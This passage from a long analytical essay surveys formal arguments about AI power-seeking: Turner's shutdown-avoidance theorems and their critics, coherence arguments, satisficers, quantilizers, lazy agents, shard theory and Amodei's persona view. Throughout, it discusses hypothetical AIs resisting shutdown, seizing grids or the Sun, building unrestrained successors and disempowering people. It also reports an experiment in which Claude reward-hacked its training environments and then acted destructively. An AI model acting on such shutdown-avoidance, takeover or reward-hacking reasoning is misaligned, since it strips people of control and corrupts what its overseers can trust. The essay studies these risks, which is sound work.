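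The futures have to match step by step, and they often don't. In the toy case, the agent can reach shutdown one step sooner than any of the three places. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare shutdown with the junction itself and be equally likely to choose either.

The other main theorem removes this difficulty by considering an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that the journey no longer matters. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of long-run patterns, such as staying in one place for ever or going round a loop. If *D* contains a copy of *D*′, and neither shares any states with the agent's other useful long-run patterns, then

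P(*D*, average) ≥most P(*D*′, average)

In the toy case, *D* is the three places and *D*′ is shutdown. Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man. Once the ghosts catch the player, the game stays on the "game over" screen forever, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's actual score.

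Nevertheless, the action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power is an average, which a few very good results can raise. Suppose one position is worth 10 to a third of all agents and 3 to the rest, for an average of 5.3. If another position is worth 4 to every agent, two thirds of them would prefer it despite its lower average.

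### Theorems about agents with many goals

These results don't assume that the agent has a single narrow goal. Suppose the agent in the toy case has ten goals, and each ending's total is the sum of its random scores on those goals. The four totals are still independent draws from the same distribution, so the agent still avoids shutdown with probability 3/4, as it would with a thousand goals.

The result changes if one of the goals favours one side. Suppose the three places all involve disempowering humanity, and the agent's dislike of this lowers the value of each by the same amount. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 before this deduction, a deduction of 0.25 lowers the chance of avoiding shutdown from 75% to about 50%. A deduction of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%, and a deduction of 1 to zero.

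Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier proved a theorem about trade-offs between goals, using an agent with a separate utility function for each region of the universe. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of one region is worth at most *c* to the agent. If the agent can take resources from that region and gain more than *c* by using them elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. The AI that accepted a 50-point loss for 380,000 points of sunlight was making the same comparison. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the human region's weight is an input to the model, and that designers would presumably make it large. The agent would then want to move resources into the human region. The theorem gives the size of gain that would outweigh a given concern for people, but it doesn't establish how large that concern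 would be.

Turner and colleagues assume in their theorems that the agent chooses optimally. They acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely do so in complicated environments, and that most real tasks involve information the agent cannot see, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Their theorems also give equal weight to every arrangement of the rewards, which makes sense only if we don't know the agent's goals.

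### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems concern options and shutdown, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

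Thorstad points out that an agent whose goal was to save the whales would gain power, in the theorems' sense, by getting into a better position to save them. An agent that thought shutdown best could even seek power by shutting itself down. Preserving options can also be harmless. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most optimal agents would avoid smashing a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves them with fewer options.

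He is right about what the theorems prove, but the remaining gap may be smaller than the whale example suggests, because people control the off switch. An AI that would lose a great deal by being switched off has a reason to take that control from them. But it might instead stay on by being so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. Its choice would depend on its chances of success and on how much it minds disempowering people, and the model includes neither.

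### Dreamland

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would remain after a simple fix. The fix replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. There it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem about actions implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If 97 dream states replaced shutdown in the toy case, 97% of agents would end up in Dreamland.

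A defender could accept this, but they would then have to accept that we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are much alike, and would value all the dream states about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply. But if a large network of states can count for no more than a single state, we can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

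Some of the argument survives if the 97 dream states all have the same value to the agent. They then count as one ending, and the chance of avoiding them is 3/4 again. The chance depends on how many endings differ in ways the agent cares about, and for many goals the outside world probably has more of those than a sheep-counting program does. But that is a judgement about what the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to work without any such judgement.

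### What permuted agents say about a real one

The remaining objection is to the permutations themselves. Thorstad describes an agent that can enter either of the two rooms or shut itself down. It values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left-hand room at 2, each spot in the right-hand room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts itself down. If we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a spot in either room, the agent would go into that room instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the swapped values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them.

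He extends his example of the old lady, in which helping her is worth 1 and robbing her −100, by adding the options of blackmailing her (−150) and murdering her (−500). There are again 24 ways to assign these values to the actions, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. This doesn't mean he has a 75% chance of committing a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the share further but would hardly make him more dangerous.

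This objection is the strongest, because it applies even if avoiding shutdown would lead directly to takeover. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They say that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking. They acknowledge that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

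How much the permutations matter probably depends on which outcomes they swap. Human writing contains a great deal about robbery and kindness, and developers would soon notice a model that confused them. Training offers no such check for outcomes on the scale of the Sun, so it is more reasonable to assume ignorance there. But an AI that had learned why robbery is wrong would have some basis for judging those larger outcomes.

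### Random desires and first moves

In *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires, but his results are still weaker than Bostrom's claims. He calls the superintelligence Sia and draws its desires at random, with no possible world favoured in advance and its desire for each world independent of its desire for any other. He proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds three biases in what it chooses overall.

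Sia tends to leave less to chance. An action with a certain outcome might suit it extremely well or extremely badly, while an action that could have many different outcomes will usually be worth something near the average. When Sia picks the best of several actions, the ones with more extreme values win more often. If the desires follow a bell curve, the spread in an action's expected utility is proportional to

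√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for an even gamble between four. The effect can be mild. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can choose between two outcomes later if it keeps its desires, but will certainly pick one particular outcome if it changes them. Even if Sia cares about the change itself, there are three possible endings, and two require keeping its desires. If the values Sia assigns to these endings come from the same range, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3, for the same reason that the agent in the toy case avoids shutdown.

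The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for a hundred days, and taking one ends the game. On the first day, it will almost certainly wait. This resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more later choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

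Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. He thinks the biases he does find give at most weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. Getting rid of people might leave a superintelligence with fewer choices to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. A plan to kill people might also leave a great deal to chance, because their response would be unpredictable.

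A commenter on the draft objected to how Gallow applies the result about two actions to decisions with several steps. Applied that way, the result compares two complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. In the toy case, the agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to any particular place as to prefer that place to shutdown, yet it goes to the junction three times out of four. Similarly, nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology, even if no single plan of that kind were more likely than some rival to be preferred.

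Gallow replied to the commenter that more plans begin by gaining power, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter answered that even if the environment were completely predictable and the number of available actions stayed the same, technology would still help by making each later action more effective. That seems right when Sia cares only about the results, but Gallow also lets it care about how it gets them. A Sia that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to stop to acquire more resources.

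### When power can rank an agent's options

Tarsney's proof clarifies when more power is sure to help an agent. He considers an agent that makes a series of choices leading to a final outcome. From any position, the agent can bring about certain lotteries, which are probability distributions over the possible outcomes. Tarsney counts position A as more powerful than position B if the agent can bring about every lottery from A that it can from B, plus at least one more.

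He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is random in a weak sense. The random process treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and has no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between everything. Under these assumptions, the agent is more likely to choose A than B. A can never be worse, because the agent could do in A whatever it would have done in B. And for any extra lottery in A, some utility functions rank it above everything in B. They still do so after very small changes to their numbers, so there is a nonzero chance that the agent has one of them.

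If A extends what the agent can do in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers A to B. Whatever lottery the agent would have chosen in B, it can do slightly better in A by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would also give something up, or run some risk, to get A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to extending what an agent can do in this way. Survival usually helps too, since a living agent can generally get the same result as dying by doing nothing.

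But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses two positions, which we can call Veto and Boost. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In Veto, the agent rules out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In Boost, the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/6.

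| Agent | Expected utility in Veto | In Boost | With absolute power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The easy-to-please agent uses Veto to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent uses Boost to improve its chance of the one outcome it wants. We can't say which position a random agent will probably choose unless we know which kind of agent is more common, and calling one position more powerful would not help.

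### Why near-absolute power is different

An agent has absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. It can then produce every possible lottery, including all those available in Veto and Boost, so no expected-utility maximiser is worse off with absolute power than in either case. Expected utility also changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

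Tarsney's result therefore matters most for a superintelligence. People and present-day AI systems nearly always have to give up some options to get others, and we may be unable to predict such choices without knowing the agent's goals. A superintelligence is the agent most likely to have near-absolute power within reach. If it did, we could predict that it would find this power useful even if we knew almost nothing about its goals. In a world with many powerful agents, where none could hope for near-absolute power, Tarsney thinks we might learn little from convergence.

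Even absolute power may not be worth the risk of seeking it. The easy-to-please agent already gets the maximum of 1 in Veto, so it would gain nothing from absolute power. The hard-to-please agent gets 1/2 in Boost, so if failure were worth 0 to it, it would seek absolute power only if its chance of success were above 1/2. Tarsney accordingly says that such power will tempt most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He leaves open how often a random agent would seek it when the chance of success was low.

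The result also depends on the agent maximising expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. He does not argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals. An agent can also have absolute power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one can gain power only if others lose some. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for this to later work.

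In Tarsney's basic model, the agent's utility depends only on the final outcome, so how it came to power makes no difference. But if an outcome includes its history, one possible outcome is that people stay in control throughout. An AI that seizes power makes this outcome impossible, so no takeover could give it absolute power in Tarsney's sense. This would hardly matter to an AI with random goals, because the lost outcome would be one among a vast number. But if its developers had made it value that outcome above all others, a takeover would rule out the outcome it most wanted.

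## Whether a highly capable agent must push its goals to the limit

Tarsney's results are about an agent that maximises expected utility. People often settle for less than the best, and their preferences are sometimes inconsistent, so a superintelligence might not be a maximiser either. The usual reason to expect that it would be is the coherence argument, which holds that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give things up for nothing, and that a highly capable AI would not make such mistakes.

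### A penny for a slice of pizza

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts two free swaps, pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, and ends up with the original slice, a penny poorer. If he would pay a penny for every swap, he would lose three cents a round, or $30 over a thousand rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump. As with the driver between Memphis, New York and Chicago, no set of scores could produce these choices.

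The argument has two premises. First, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Second, a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, because training or self-improvement will have removed the habit. The argument concludes that such an AI will choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that an AI would still look coherent to us if its remaining mistakes were too subtle for people to notice.

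The argument also applies to agents with several goals. Yudkowsky's Alice likes both apples and oranges, and starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She lost them because she gave up four apples for each orange when buying but accepted only two or three when selling. To be sure of avoiding such losses, she needs a consistent exchange rate between the two fruits. Similarly, a hospital administrator who wants to save both children and old people needs a consistent rate between them. Without one, he could save fewer of one group than he was able to, without saving any more of the other.

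Coherence would therefore give an AI a single set of exchange rates among its many goals, but it doesn't limit what those rates are. In the ten-goal example, the AI with the logarithmic goal and the 50-point aversion is coherent, and it leaves people in control. An agent can maximize its total utility without pushing any particular goal to the limit.

### What maximising rules out

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the argument's conclusion is nearly empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, we can write a function that gives it a point each time it does what it actually does and nothing when it does anything else. A robot that only twitches would maximise a function that rewards twitching. Even the diner is coherent if his utility depends on the whole evening, since he may enjoy being offered pineapple, onion and mushroom in turn enough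 to pay a penny for it.

We can't predict an agent's behavior without saying what its utility function is about. The familiar fears concern functions that score states of the world, for example by the number of paperclips in them. The coherence argument doesn't establish that an AI would have such a function.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that coherence arguments may count against behaviour even where they don't rule it out. An AI can enjoy trading in circles without contradiction, but it will make less money than one that doesn't trade this way, and a company that trains AIs on their profits will soon get rid of the habit. Other defenders of coherence arguments make the same point about training in general, since developers mostly grade AIs on what they achieve.

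This is a good answer to the twitching robot. But it relies on how companies train AIs, and training also affects what else an AI cares about. A company could grade its trading AI on profits and penalise fraud. The resulting utility function might count honest dealing as well as money, and it would be just as coherent as one that counted only money.

Tarsney is sceptical of the coherence argument, and cites Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales as recent critics. Bales doubts that an advanced AI would avoid every sure loss. He points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a circle even when each member is consistent. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

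- the first prefers X to Y and Y to Z;
- the second prefers Y to Z and Z to X;
- the third prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Two of the three directors then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority's preferences form a circle. Boards like this survive in highly competitive markets, presumably because few outsiders can exploit the circle, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk. An AI might likewise keep an inconsistency that rarely causes it problems. Training would then make AIs more coherent only where incoherence causes serious problems.

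### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the first step of the argument is false. The most cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for the agent to count as an expected-utility maximiser. It has nothing to do with sure losses. One condition is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

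An agent that has to choose between two options may still have incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Suppose somebody can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and has no preference. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. The dollar may well not change her mind, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such preferences are very common in ordinary life, and argue that decision theory should accommodate them.

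There is a money pump for gaps too. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She may swap them for the album, because she doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar.

Thornley proposes a rule that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. She turned down the egg with a dollar, so the rule forbids her to accept the egg without one, and she keeps the album. He proves that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences contain no cycles, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent is safe from every money pump that exploits gaps, yet it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. The best money pumps for the other three conditions, by the philosopher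 Johan Gustafsson, assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they don't work against it either.

A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* challenged Thornley to describe a system with incomplete preferences that was highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful, and didn't seem very dumb. Thornley replied that he was working on it. The challenge is reasonable, because an agent that can avoid sure losses may still be bad at its job.

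Gaps in an AI's preferences also might not make it safe. Suppose an AI had a gap between leaving people in control and taking a galaxy. Offering it a second galaxy might not make it prefer taking them, whereas a linear maximiser would always prefer to take over for some number of galaxies. But an AI with no preference either way might still take the first galaxy. It would need a further rule to prevent this, such as leaving things as they are unless it prefers the change.

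### When "good enough" includes a takeover

Developers might instead build a satisficer, which accepts any option that meets a set standard. Suppose they ask one for at least a 99% chance of keeping a hospital's lights on for a year. Buying two generators would meet the standard, and so would seizing the national grid. The satisficer has no reason to prefer either plan, so it will accept whichever it considers first.

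A stricter standard makes matters worse. If the developers asked for a probability of 99.9999999%, the generators might not be reliable enough, and seizing the grid might be the only plan that qualifies. Capping the amount of electricity wouldn't help, because the AI could seize the grid and deliver exactly as much as the hospital uses. The standard restricts the result but not the means, which are what make the plan extreme.

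Satisficers with random goals also tend to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent that can either shut down or go to a junction with three places beyond it picks at random among the endings that are good enough. Because the values are random, it is equally likely to pick each of the four endings, so it goes to the junction with probability 3/4, as a maximiser would. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to many kinds of agent that don't choose optimally. The extended theorems depend on how easily a change of goal would redirect the agent. Thorstad's objection still applies, because a real AI's goals are not random.

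*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes agents that aim for set targets on several criteria. Such an agent doesn't try to exceed its targets, so it wouldn't strip resources from everything its designers left out of its criteria, as the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does. But it meets the targets only on average. An agent that should obtain 100 gigawatts on average could buy 100 gigawatts, or it could gamble on a 1% chance of 10,000. Its designers would have to add a criterion that ruled out the gamble.

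### Picking at random from the better plans

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits how it pursues a goal by starting from plans that people already consider ordinary. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that, say, a competent person doing the job would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

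If *P*(*x*) is the base probability of plan *x*, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it is

*Q*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) ÷ *q* if the plan is in the top fraction, and 0 if it isn't

Dividing by *q* makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. (If several plans tie at the cut-off, the version in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shares out what is left among them in proportion to their base probabilities.) So *Q*(*x*) is never more than *P*(*x*) ÷ *q*. If plan *x* does an amount of harm *h*(*x*), which is never negative, adding up over all plans gives

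Σ *Q*(*x*) *h*(*x*) ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × Σ *P*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the AI picked an ordinary plan at random.

Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, one of which is disastrous, and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer picks at random from the best 10,000, so its chance of picking the disastrous plan is at most one in 10,000, even if the designers don't know which plan that is. A maximiser would certainly pick the disastrous plan if it scored highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer's choice to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple.

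Unfortunately, the same calculation applies to brilliant plans. If an ordinary plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of curing a disease, quantilizing can multiply that chance by at most 1/*q*.

| *q* | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million disaster | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-billion breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a million | one in a billion |
| 0.01 | one in 10,000 | one in 10 million |
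| 0.000001 | 100% | one in 1,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 100% | 100% |

Once the breakthrough is likely, the bound gives no protection against the disaster. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to jobs that people already do well fairly often. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limits on optimisation are likely to reduce performance significantly and probably would not be worth that loss.

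The bound also needs a trustworthy base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. An AI could learn one by imitating people, but only imperfectly. If people choose the disastrous plan once in a million times and the AI's model of them puts it at one in 10,000, the bound rises to one in 100. The bound also requires that a plan be no more harmful when an AI carries it out than when a person does. One investor selling a share is harmless, but a million copies of an AI selling at the same moment could crash the market.

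Small risks also add up when an AI acts repeatedly. An AI that makes 10,000 separate plans, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, would cause about one disaster on average. Quantilizing the individual steps of a plan is riskier still, because each step can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by 1/*q*. With *q* at 0.01, three steps can make that sequence a million times more likely.

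A commenter on the forum post *Laziness in AI* imagines an AI that needs ten steps to build a bomb and has a 0.1% chance of taking the next step each time it acts. If it keeps its progress and nobody notices, it has a 54% chance of finishing the bomb within 10,000 actions and a 99.5% chance within 20,000.

Randomness can also help when the AI's measure of success might be faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that sees rewards that may be wrong, so the highest reward may come from a fault. A quantilizing agent picks at random among the states where the observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going where it looks highest. Someone has to set that threshold, and the paper leaves open when an agent could work it out for itself.

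### A lazy AI and its hard-working servant

*Laziness in AI* proposes giving an AI a dislike of hard work, on the reasoning that no lazy person has ever tried to take over the world. Half of the AI's utility would depend on not working above some level in the next hour, half of the remainder on the hour after that, and so on. Staying within the limit for the first three hours would therefore secure 87.5% of its utility.

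Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a very lazy person might jump at an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do everything for him. Suppose an AI loses a point for each hour it works and faces a 1,000-hour job. If it can spend 10 hours building a tireless AI to do the job instead, it saves 990 points, and the new AI has no dislike of work to hold it back.

The loophole exists because the penalty covers only the AI's own work. If the AI also lost a point for each hour its servant worked, and the servant took as long over the job, the AI would lose 1,010 points by building the servant and 1,000 by doing the job itself. A commenter on *Laziness in AI* suggests counting the physical energy each plan would use, including any used by a servant. An AI that liked to see people smile would then rather speak kindly to them than wire up their facial muscles. But some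 disasters take very little energy. Flooding a town by opening the gates of a dam, for example, takes far less energy than rebuilding the town.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI might build the servant even if it didn't mind work. An AI that does whatever gets the job done and then stops could find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI or to cure its own laziness. If one in a thousand of the plans it finds acceptable involves such a change, and it picks among them at random, there is a 99.3% chance that it will have made the change within 5,000 jobs. The harder-working AI would have no reason to change back. This is a persuasive argument against relying on an AI that doesn't care how the job gets done. It doesn't apply in the same way to an AI that counts building an unrestrained successor as a bad outcome, because that AI would have a reason to choose a different plan.

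In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a huge international project to train a lazy AI by penalising it for doing more than a problem needs or for persisting too long. They don't expect companies to try this, since lazy AIs would be less profitable. They predict that the training would produce "something like a surface patch", which would fail by the time the AI was capable enough to cure cancer and was modifying itself.

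Their main argument is that pushing goals without limit is the simpler and more stable structure. They call this a recurring lesson of "all of the research on this problem to date", but they name none of it. The difficulties with satisficers, quantilizers and lazy agents give the argument some support, because each repair adds another condition that training must get right. The claim about stability is also supported by the fact that a lazy agent can become hard-working but not the reverse.

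Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that unlimited pushing is the simpler structure is harder to accept, and it is a conjecture about systems that nobody has built. Training doesn't search through English sentences for the shortest, so it needn't favor "get as much as possible" over "get enough, by ordinary means, and don't build anything that gets more". Stopping can also be easier to compute. A tenant who wants a flat that scores at least 5 can sign for the first one she finds, but to find the best flat in the city she would have to view them all. Evolution gave animals many drives that switch off, including hunger and thirst. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply with their addition argument, that one drive that never switches off can keep the whole agent going, but that argument is about having many drives and doesn't show that unlimited pushing is simpler.

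They also ask people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they would consider letting a friendly genie wipe out malaria if it offered to and explained every side effect. But wiping out malaria takes nothing from anyone, so someone who said yes might still refuse to take over the world.

Another way to restrain an AI is to limit how far ahead training rewards it for planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training in which nothing that happens after a set time affects the AI's updates. This needn't make the AI worse at short tasks. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which an AI agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training could teach the agent to write weak tests that its program would easily pass. Limiting the training in this way, and having somebody approve each step, avoided the problem. Such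 training removes one incentive for elaborate plans, though a model could still have learned to plan ahead from something else.

### An agent made of competing drives

Satisficers and quantilizers have one measure of success but do not maximize it. With shard theory, Turner and the AI researcher Quintin Pope suggested in 2022 that trained agents may have no single measure. Training strengthens whatever led to reward in a particular kind of situation. A model trained on many tasks might therefore acquire several drives, which Turner and Pope call shards. It might have one drive to finish programs, another to keep users calm and a third to avoid deleting files, each active mainly in situations like the ones that formed it.

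In an agent with many drives, any drive that conflicts with an extreme plan could stop it at any point, from the first idea to the last step. Suppose a takeover requires 50 steps, and at each step there is a 10% chance that an opposing drive stops it. If the chances are independent, the plan succeeds 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about once in 200 attempts. But a capable agent might foresee the opposition and plan around it, as people trying to quit smoking do when they ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. A takeover might also be so unlike anything in training that the drives that should oppose it never become active.

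Each drive could also have a veto, so that the agent changes course only when the change leaves no drive less satisfied. Such an agent has preferential gaps, because it prefers neither option when its drives disagree. If one of its drives is to keep people in control, the agent would not take control from them, no matter how many galaxies it would gain.

But vetoes can block trades that would benefit every drive, and allowing those trades can remove the protection that vetoes give. Suppose an agent has one drive for building power plants and another for people staying in control. On Monday it can do something that gives the building drive 10 points and takes 1 from the control drive. On Tuesday it can do something that gives the control drive 10 points and takes 1 from the building drive. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will later be able to seize the Sun, which would give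 the building drive 380,000 points and take 50 from the control drive.

| Agreement between the drives | Building drive, on average | Control drive, on average | Seizes the Sun if it can? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drive vetoes every loss | 0 | 0 | No |
| Accept Monday's and Tuesday's offers, refuse the Sun | 9 | 9 | No |
| Refuse Monday's offer, accept Tuesday's and the Sun | 379 | 9.95 | Yes |

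Both drives do better under the second agreement than under the first, and better still under the third. The control drive loses an average of 0.05 points by giving up its veto over the Sun, but avoids losing 1 point on Monday. By accepting Monday's offer in the second agreement, the agent traded one control point for 10 building points. At that rate, the Sun is worth 38,000 control points, so refusing it would be consistent with accepting Monday's offer only if the control drive counted disempowerment as a loss of more than 38,000 points.

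This is one way an agent with many drives could settle into a single consistent trade-off, as defenders of the coherence argument expect. Whether it then takes extreme actions depends on the size of the counterweight, as it did for the AI with ten goals. But the third agreement works only if the drives foresee the chance to seize the Sun, compare gains and losses accurately, and bind the agent in advance so that the control drive can't go back on the agreement when the chance arrives. An agent that was bad at this would keep its vetoes and waste Monday's and Tuesday's offers. A more capable agent would probably waste fewer offers, so the disorder that protects people from a weak agent might not last as the agent improved.

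## Whether more capable models act more as if they had one goal

As an agent with many competing drives grows more capable, it might settle into one consistent trade-off among them, or it might stay as inconsistent as before and just get better at tasks. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, but they can ask language models of different sizes the same question a hundred times each and see whether the larger models answer more consistently.

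### Characters learned from text

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the usual argument for takeover, in which a model trained on many different tasks learns to seek power everywhere because gaining power helps with most of them. He thinks that people who call this outcome inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He singles out one of the argument's hidden assumptions, that the model has a single narrow goal and chooses its actions purely by whether they advance it.

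His alternative starts from how models are trained. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing (pre-training), and predicting what a character in a novel will say requires some grasp of what that character wants. Amodei says models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", in this way. He says later training, which shapes how the model behaves with users, mostly selects among these personas instead of giving the model a new goal. He also mentions a stronger hypothesis, that the mechanisms behind the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude first arose as ways of simulating characters. Anthropic's researchers were still looking for ways to test this hypothesis when he wrote.

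One of the experiments he describes fits this picture. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training environments, but Claude cheated in some where it was possible. It then began to behave destructively in other ways unrelated to the tasks. On Amodei's account, the model had concluded that it must be a "bad person" and behaved like one. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its environments. Cheating earned the same reward under both instructions, so the change in Claude's other behaviour would not be explained by a simple desire for reward, but would be explained by a persona, since a person who cheats with permission isn't a bad person. The experiment is still not very reassuring, because if a model acquires its motives together, as parts of a character, one flaw in training can lead to many others.

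Amodei still thinks AI could destroy humanity without having a single goal. Models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some are focused and persistent, some are destructive, and one that was all three could be catastrophic in a very capable model. An AI might absorb science-fiction stories in which machines rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game it wins by defeating all the other players. It might have the personality of an evil mastermind and seek power because it enjoys the role more than anything power could bring. Tests might miss all of this, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

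This milder argument doesn't require an AI to be single-minded, but it still requires coherence. For example, an AI that thought it was in a video game would have to keep believing that for long enough to win. Amodei expects models to get better at sticking to a course of action, since longer jobs require it. He cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

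Amodei's critics say that he misdescribes the people he disagrees with. *On the Adolescence of Technology* calls his passage about narrow goals "a clear strawmanning of the position of the worried", and quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". Yudkowsky explains that he and others used the example of an AI that wanted only paperclips because it is easier to follow than one that wants paperclips, staples, giant mechanical clocks and a hundred other things. Harlan Stewart, also quoted in the post, complains that Amodei never says which critics he means, so nobody can check whether the description fits them.

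The complaint is fair for Yudkowsky and Soares's recent writing, in which the superintelligence cares about millions of strange things. It is less fair for the older examples, which many readers know best, because those did have one goal. Yudkowsky is also right that the number of goals doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would take extreme actions. But he describes the hundred terms in his AI's utility function as levelling off at different rates, so a strong enough aversion to disempowering people would outweigh them all, as in the ten-goal example.

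Amodei also argued that real models are psychologically messy. *On the Adolescence of Technology* agrees that current models are, but predicts that a sufficiently advanced AI will "get over it" and act optimally, because the mess comes from limitations that will disappear. People have tried to test whether this happens as models improve.

### A survey about hot messes

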